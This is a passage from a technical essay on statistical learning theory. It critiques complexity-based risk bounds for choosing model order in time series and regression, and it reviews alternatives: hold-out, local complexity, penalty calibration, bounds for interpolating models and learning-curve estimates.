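From order 1 to order 10, this square root slightly more than doubles with $n = 12{,}150$, while the Gaussian complexity of the stationary class rises at least 300-fold.

For unbounded losses, they replace the cap with an assumption that every forecaster's root-mean-square loss is at most some number $M$. For models with growing memory, they limit each forecaster to its most recent $d$ inputs and add a correction, which shrinks quickly as $d$ grows because the weights on old observations fade. The new theorem also uses the mixing coefficient at a gap shortened by the memory length and requires blocks longer than the memory, which fixes the gap problem in the Treasury study.

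The main example is the volatility of IBM shares, with 12,541 daily returns from January 1962 to October 2011, less 688 days on which the price did not move. The loss is the absolute error in predicting the logarithm of the squared return. The table shows three models. Its AIC column gives each model's AIC minus that of always predicting the mean, and lower values are better.

| Model | Training error | AIC relative to the mean | 95 percent risk bound |
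|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic volatility (hidden, changing variance) | 1.44 | −2,816 | 15.92 |
| AR(2) | 1.49 | −348 | 15.00 |
| Mean | 1.51 | 0 | 12.63 |

McDonald and colleagues choose the mean and infer that the volatility model is probably overfitting. But as with interest rates, no pattern in the data could have changed the choice. The bound for AR(2) exceeds its training error by 13.51, so even with zero training error, AR(2) would have had a larger bound than the mean.

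These bounds also add nothing to the paper's assumptions. The paper sets $M$ to 2.22 for this example. An average loss can never exceed the root-mean-square loss, so the assumption already limits the risk to 2.22, far below 12.63.

Their second example is a standard economic model of output, consumption, investment and hours worked, fitted to 245 quarters of US data. They estimate that these amount to about 25 independent observations and obtain a bound of 2.29 for a training error of 0.046. With $M = 0.1$, the assumption again gives a tighter limit than the theorem. They say that macroeconomic series are too short for a nontrivial bound, and concede in a footnote that nobody can verify beta-mixing from the data.

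Lunde and Shalizi later described bounds of this kind as "often extremely conservative", which they attributed to the range of processes the bounds must cover. They instead estimate the gap between risk and training error for the series at hand by repeatedly resampling blocks of it and refitting the forecaster. Their intervals are valid only in the limit of long series, so unlike the bounds, they carry no guarantee at a fixed sample size.

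## How well the method selects, and what to do when the bound is too loose

Structural risk minimization always returns an order and a bound on risk, even when the data did not affect the order and the bound is uninformative. Three short calculations show whether this has happened.

### Checks on a computed bound

An analyst can first compare the selected predictor's risk limit with the limit for a forecast that needs no fitting, such as always predicting zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the risk of such a forecast is at most its training error plus $M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. If this limit is lower than the selected predictor's, fitting a model has not improved the guaranteed accuracy. The interest-rate forecaster fails this check. The earlier example with five orders passes it narrowly. The zero forecast belongs to every class there, so its training error is at least 0.400 and its limit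 at least 0.412, compared with 0.380 for order 5.

Another useful check is the confidence term's share of the bound, which was about 95 percent in the interest-rate study. The chosen order may still be reasonable when this share is large, because the confidence term is nearly the same at every order.

The last check is whether SRM could have selected a higher order at all. As in the interest-rate study, it could not if the penalty rises between the two orders by more than the training error at the lower one. When the data are noisy, a smaller rise is enough to rule out the higher order. If the noise variance in the five-order example is 0.19, going beyond order 5 can lower the training error by only about 0.03, while the penalty terms rise by 0.050 at order 10, so SRM would have rejected order 10 however useful its extra features were.

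### Experiments with a known target

A bound can fail these checks and still rank the orders well. To test that, researchers need problems where they know the true risk. In *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) used inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a target that divides this interval into 100 equal pieces with alternating labels. They flipped 20 percent of the labels at random. The class of order $d$ contains the functions that switch label at most $d$ times, and an algorithm can exactly minimize the training error over this class.

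They compared three rules. The first was SRM with a penalty based on the VC dimension. Minimum description length chooses the model that gives the shortest encoding of the labels, counting both the model and its mistakes. Hold-out fits the candidates on 90 percent of the data and picks the one with the lowest error on the rest.

The VC rule was competitive only after Kearns and colleagues removed a logarithmic factor from its penalty. With 2,000 examples, order 100 and a training error of 20 percent, the original penalty is 0.55, which limits the error rate only to 75 percent, higher than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. Without the factor the penalty is 0.16, but the sum of training error and penalty is no longer a proven limit.

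No rule was best at every sample size. Below about 1,000 examples, minimum description length had the lowest error, although it chose the shortest function that fitted every label, including the noisy ones. At 2,000 examples, that function has about 680 switches. The VC rule chose too few switches until about 1,500 examples, but it had the lowest error between about 1,000 and 2,500. Hold-out never had the lowest error, but it stayed fairly close to the best rule. Halving the VC penalty lowered the error on small samples and caused overfitting on larger ones.

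Kearns and colleagues then proved that adjusting the formula cannot solve the problem. Their theorem covers every rule that scores an order by a fixed formula that increases with both the training error and the ratio $d/n$. They construct two learning problems, A and B. In A, the true label is constant, so the best order is 0, but the training error falls steadily as the extra switches fit the noise. In B, the training error stays level until order $n/2$, where the true error drops to zero.

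1. Suppose the rule succeeds on problem B, which means that it chooses an order of at least $n/2$.
2. At low orders, training error is higher in A than in B, so the rule scores these orders at least as badly in A.
3. At the order chosen in B, the training error in A is already zero, so the score in A is no worse than it was in B.
4. That order beat the low orders in B, so it also beats them in A, and the rule fits the noise.

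At every sample size, the rule's error therefore exceeds the best available error by a fixed amount on at least one of the two problems. Hold-out does well on both because it measures each candidate's error directly.

A Gaussian complexity penalty also depends on the observed inputs, so the theorem does not apply to it. However, it has a related weakness because it does not depend on the targets. Two problems with the same inputs and classes get the same penalties even if one target is simple and the other complicated.

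Lozano reran the interval problem in 2000 with a Rademacher penalty, using 50 to 2,000 examples and averaging over 10 trials. The Rademacher penalty gave a lower error than the VC penalty up to about 1,300 examples and about the same error beyond that. It matched a 10 percent hold-out up to about 900 examples and did better on larger samples. It also reached the right order with fewer examples than the VC penalty and did not overshoot on larger samples. Halving the VC penalty had not achieved both.

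Lozano's experiment is encouraging evidence for data-dependent penalties, but it does not test the risk bound. Lozano added a single draw of the penalty to the training error, without the factor of 2 that symmetrization requires and without a confidence term. The successful rule therefore used about half the complexity term of a valid bound. The experiment also used random signs instead of normal noise, and tested only one artificial problem that suits exact search.

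For orders up to about 200, which include the correct one, the VC penalty was closer than the Rademacher penalty to the actual gap between training error and risk, but at 1,000 examples it still chose too low an order. A penalty can be nearly right in size and still choose badly, because selection depends on how fast the penalty rises from one order to the next.

Evidence from regression is less settled. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman claimed in 2001 that SRM selects models poorly and that AIC predicts better. *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression* examined that claim by comparing SRM, AIC and BIC, and noted that there was no consensus on the best method for finite samples, even for linear estimators. Its SRM uses the VC dimension, so the dispute provides little evidence about Gaussian complexity.

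The VC bounds for regression have a different form, which avoids the large additive confidence term. Lindley, Dervilis and Worden (2025), in *On the use of Statistical Learning Theory for model selection*, use one to choose a smoother for the simulated vibration of a mass on a spring. Their bound divides the training error by

$$1 - c\sqrt{\eta}, \qquad \eta = a_1\,\frac{h\,[\ln(a_2 n/h) + 1] - \ln(\delta/4)}{n},$$

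where $h$ is the VC dimension, and it is infinite if this number is zero or less. With the constants $a_1$, $a_2$ and $c$ all set to 1, $h = 10$ and 95 percent confidence, the limit is 1.8 times the training error for 251 measurements and 3.6 times for 63. The price is that the analyst has to choose the constants to suit the problem. Lindley and colleagues found that building knowledge of the physics into the smoother lowered the guaranteed risk. An analyst can often gain more in this way, by finding a class that fits well at low complexity, than by refining the inequality.

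### Holding out part of the data

Hold-out is the simplest remedy for a loose bound. The analyst fits one predictor per order on part of the data and computes its average loss on the remaining $m$ observations. These observations played no part in the fitting, so each predictor is a fixed function as far as they are concerned, and Hoeffding's inequality applies without any complexity term. With $K$ orders, the union bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

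$$R(\hat f_k) \le \text{held-out error of } \hat f_k + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2m}} \quad\text{for every } k.$$

In the five-order example, holding out 2,000 of the 10,000 observations gives a margin of 0.034. The table compares the resulting limits with the SRM totals, using the average held-out error that the least-squares formulas predict for fits on the remaining 8,000.

| Order | SRM total | Expected held-out error | Hold-out limit |
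|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.400 | 0.434 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 0.300 | 0.334 |
| 5 | 0.380 | 0.220 | 0.254 |
| 10 | 0.411 | 0.200 | 0.234 |
| 20 | 0.474 | 0.196 | 0.230 |

Hold-out would almost certainly choose order 20, and it would guarantee a risk of about 0.23 instead of 0.38 because its bound has no complexity term. Bartlett and colleagues state the corresponding oracle inequality, which shows that, on average, hold-out does as well as the best trade-off between approximation error and the actual overfitting in each class, up to terms of order $\sqrt{\ln k/m}$ and $1/\sqrt{2m}$.

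Hold-out leaves less data for fitting, which matters little in the example, where fitting 20 weights on 8,000 observations instead of 10,000 raises the risk by about 0.0001. The increase can be much larger in other problems. Kearns and colleagues prove that the error of hold-out is at most that of any other selection method given only the fitting part of the data, plus a term of order $\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)/m}$. This result holds for every problem, but it compares hold-out only with methods that don't use the withheld observations. In some problems the achievable error drops abruptly once the sample passes a certain size, and withholding observations may leave too few to reach that size.

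After choosing an order, analysts commonly refit the predictor on all the data. This usually improves it, but the guarantee covers only the version fitted on the smaller part. Many analysts also average over several splits, so that every observation is used for fitting in some of them. The test sets are then no longer independent, and Kearns and colleagues could not extend their theorem to this procedure.

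For a time series, the held-out part should come last, after a gap long enough for the dependence to fade. Its effective sample size replaces $m$, which can leave the bound as loose as before. Holding out the last fifth of the interest-rate series leaves about 173 effective observations with seven-day blocks. For orders 0 to 36, the margin is then about 0.0073 even without the mixing correction, so the bound is hardly better than the published one. The cause is the cap of 0.05, which is about 400 times the average loss. Bartlett and colleagues point out that Bernstein's inequality can remove the square roots from the hold-out bound if the penalty is made slightly larger.

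### Measuring only the predictors near the best one

Another remedy is to use all the data for fitting and replace the complexity of the whole class with its local complexity. Local complexity measures only the members of the class close to the best one.

For example, suppose we fit $\hat f$ by least squares to targets $Y_i = f^*(X_i) + \sigma g_i$, where $f^*$ belongs to a class of linear predictors with $d$ weights and the $g_i$ are independent standard normal draws. Let $r$ be the root-mean-square difference between the predictions of $\hat f$ and $f^*$ on the sample.

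1. The fitted predictor's training error is at most that of $f^*$. Expanding the squares on both sides and cancelling the common terms gives

$$r^2 \le \sigma\cdot\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,\big(\hat f(X_i) - f^*(X_i)\big).$$

2. The sum is the score of the difference $\hat f - f^*$ against noise, exactly as in the definition of Gaussian complexity. Among differences of size $r$, the largest score is $2r\chi_d/\sqrt n$, where $\chi_d$ is the length of a vector of $d$ standard normal variables.
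3. Dividing by $r$ and squaring gives $r^2 \le 4\sigma^2\chi_d^2/n$, which averages $4\sigma^2 d/n$.

The factor $r$ in step 2 changes the rate. A predictor close to $f^*$ can gain only a little from fitting noise, and a small gain keeps it close. If we used the radius of the whole class instead of $r$, the bound would be of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ rather than $d/n$. With ten weights and 10,000 observations, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.032 and $d/n$ is 0.001. With a noise variance of 0.2, the local bound on $r^2$ averages 0.0008, four times the exact value of 0.0002. The complexity term of the ordinary bound was 0.155.

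For autoregressions, localization also excludes the absurd forecasters at the corners of the stationary region. Among forecasters within a given distance of the best one, the complexity at order 10 is about 3.9 times that at order 1, compared with at least 300 times over the whole region.

Local complexity bounds the distance to the best predictor in the class, so the analyst still needs a separate estimate of that predictor's risk. The argument also requires that any predictor with nearly the lowest risk make nearly the same predictions as the best one. Under squared error, this holds if the class is convex or contains the true conditional mean. Two classifiers can have almost the same error rate but disagree on many inputs, and then the local set may be no smaller than the full class. For general classes the proven constants are large, as in Bartlett and colleagues' fast-rate bound.

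### Learning the constant from the data

The local argument suggests a penalty proportional to $\sigma^2 d/n$, which has the same form as AIC's. The noise variance is usually unknown and the constants in the proofs are too large, so calibration keeps the form of the penalty and estimates the multiplier from the data.

Pascal Massart and Vincent Rivoirard explain why this is possible in *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection*. They consider nested regression models with 1, 2, 3 and more weights, where a model with $D$ weights has penalty $\kappa\sigma^2 D/n$. Each useless extra weight lowers the training error by about $\sigma^2/n$ and raises the penalty by $\kappa\sigma^2/n$, so when $\kappa < 1$, every extra weight seems worthwhile.

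The change at $\kappa = 1$ is provably abrupt. For any $\kappa$ below 1 and a large enough sample, the rule selects more than $n/2$ weights with probability close to 1, whatever the true function, and the average squared error is at least $\sigma^2/4$. For any $\kappa$ above 1, the average squared error is within a constant factor of the best in the list. The factor depends only on $\kappa$.

In a simulation with 100 observations, the true function had three terms. The selected size was very large for $\kappa$ below 1, dropped sharply near 1, and equaled 3 from $\kappa = 1.3$ upward.

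1. Fit all the models on the list, including many that are clearly too large.
2. Try penalties $aD$ for increasing values of $a$, and record the selected size for each.
3. Find the value of $a$ at which the selected size collapses. It estimates $\sigma^2/n$.
4. Select the model with the penalty $2aD$, which is the classical criterion of Colin Mallows.

The analyst can also plot training error against the number of weights and measure the slope where the curve becomes straight. In the simulation, this gave an estimate 0.988 times the true value of $\sigma^2/n$.

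The theorem that shows fixed formulas can fail does not apply to calibration, because the calibrated multiplier depends on the training errors of all the models at once. However, calibration requires a list of models that extends well beyond the useful orders. In the five-order example, training error still falls by 0.0005 per weight between orders 10 and 20, about 25 times the slope that noise alone would produce, so the straight part of the curve has not begun. The penalty must also have the right form. The proof assumes independent noise of constant variance, and the number of candidate models must not grow exponentially with the number of weights. An analyst who searches all subsets of a long list of features needs a larger penalty. For financial series with changing volatility, a useless past value lowers the training error by an amount that depends on its lag, so a single slope does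 not describe the overfitting.

Calibration selects an order but gives no bound on the risk. An analyst who needs both can calibrate on one part of the data and compute a hold-out bound on the rest.

### Models that fit the noise perfectly

None of these penalties was designed for models with so many parameters that their training error is zero, as is often the case with neural networks. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that standard image-recognition networks could fit random labels perfectly, although the same networks predicted well when trained on the true labels. A class that can fit random labels perfectly has the largest possible Rademacher complexity, so the risk bound allows any error rate.

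In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter questioned more broadly whether any bound that holds uniformly over a class could explain such results in high dimensions. Later papers confirmed that several kinds of uniform bound fail for regression models that fit noisy data exactly.

Frederic Koehler, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro replied in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* that a uniform bound can work if it covers only the predictors with zero training error. Their setting is linear regression with at least as many features as observations, independent normal inputs and normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They measure the class by its Gaussian width $W$, the average largest inner product, in absolute value, between its weight vectors and a normal vector with the same covariance as the inputs. For a large sample, every predictor in the class with zero training error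 has a risk of at most about

$$\frac{W^2}{n}.$$

In terms of Gaussian complexity, $G_n$ is close to $2W/\sqrt n$ for normal inputs, so the limit is about $G_n^2/4$. The proof uses a comparison theorem of Yehoram Gordon, a relative of the Sudakov–Fernique inequality. In outline:

1. A predictor $w$ with zero training error must satisfy $n$ equations, one per observation. In each, the difference between its prediction and that of the true weights equals the noise.
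2. Gordon's theorem replaces the $n \times d$ table of random inputs with two random vectors, one with $n$ entries and one with $d$.
3. In the simpler problem, the equations have a solution only if $\sqrt{n R(w)}$ is at most $W$ plus smaller terms. Squaring gives the limit.

This also shows why the ordinary bound fails here. No predictor has a risk below $\sigma^2$, so a class that contains a predictor with zero training error must have a Gaussian complexity of at least about $2\sigma$. In the bound for squared error capped at $M$, the complexity term is then at least $5\sigma\sqrt M$. The term can be below the cap only if $M$ exceeds $25\sigma^2$, and then the term also exceeds $25\sigma^2$. The ordinary bound therefore cannot guarantee a risk below 25 times the noise variance for such a predictor, even if the true risk is close to $\sigma^2$.

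For weight vectors of length at most $B$, the new bound is about $B^2$ times the average squared length of the inputs, divided by $n$. Koehler and colleagues combine it with a bound on the length of the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. Suppose one feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 0.707, a million weak features have a total variance of 100 and true weights of zero, and the noise variance is 0.5. With 10,000 observations, the main term of their bound is 0.605. The best possible risk is 0.5, and always predicting zero has a risk of 1. The weak features absorb the noise in such small amounts that predictions on new data are only slightly worse.

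Peter Bartlett and Philip Long had proved that no tight bound on the excess risk can depend only on the fitted predictor and the sample size. The new result is consistent with theirs because it also uses the fact that the training error is zero.

The limit is sharp for large samples but not yet practical. The theorem contains a constant that the paper proves to be at most 66. With that value, the example needs more than 30,000 observations before the theorem applies at 95 percent confidence. The proof also requires independent normal inputs, so it does not cover autoregressions, whose rows overlap.

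*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) uses Gaussian width as a main tool, together with Gordon's theorem, to study grokking, in which a model begins to predict well long after it has fitted its training data. One of its lemmas covers inputs that are only sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. But in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, the argument for one lower bound gives a much weaker result in the sub-Gaussian case than in the normal one.

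### Reading the order from a learning curve

*How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (Morawski, Després and Rehm, 2025) proposes estimating the memory of the series directly, without using a bound to compare fitted models. It defines a learning curve $\Lambda(k)$ as the uncertainty about the next value given the last $k$ values, minus the uncertainty given the whole past. Both uncertainties are entropies, which are averages of the negative logarithm of the probability. If each value depends only on the previous $m$ values, the curve is zero from $k = m$ onward, so the order is the smallest $k$ at which the curve is zero.

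Neural networks estimate the curve by measuring how much information the past carries about the future. In simulated three-dimensional series of orders 5 and 10, the estimated curve dropped to nearly zero at the correct order. Values below 0.02 were treated as zero because the estimates are noisy.

With that threshold, the rule misses weak dependence. For a single normal series, $\Lambda(k)$ is half the logarithm of the ratio of the lowest squared error achievable with $k$ past values to the lowest achievable with all of them, so a threshold of 0.02 corresponds to an excess error of about 4 percent. An AR(2) series with a second weight of 0.1 has $\Lambda(1) = 0.005$, so the rule would select order 1 at any sample size. The estimates also become less accurate in high dimensions. For a 20-dimensional normal series whose past and future have 10 units of mutual information, four of the estimators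 gave values between 2.8 and 4.4.

Morawski and colleagues propose a second rule, which trains a model at each order and chooses the order with the smallest value of risk minus $\Lambda(k)$. On a binary chain of ten million steps in which each value depends only on the previous one, this rule chose order 10 for one type of network and 9 for another. The rule fails because a perfectly trained model of order $k$ has a risk equal to the uncertainty given $k$ values, and subtracting $\Lambda(k)$ leaves the uncertainty given the whole past, which is the same at every order. The rule therefore ranks well-trained models by their estimation errors. Separately, the paper's risk bound for the best achievable forecast relies on McDonald and Shalizi's false theorem for stationary series.
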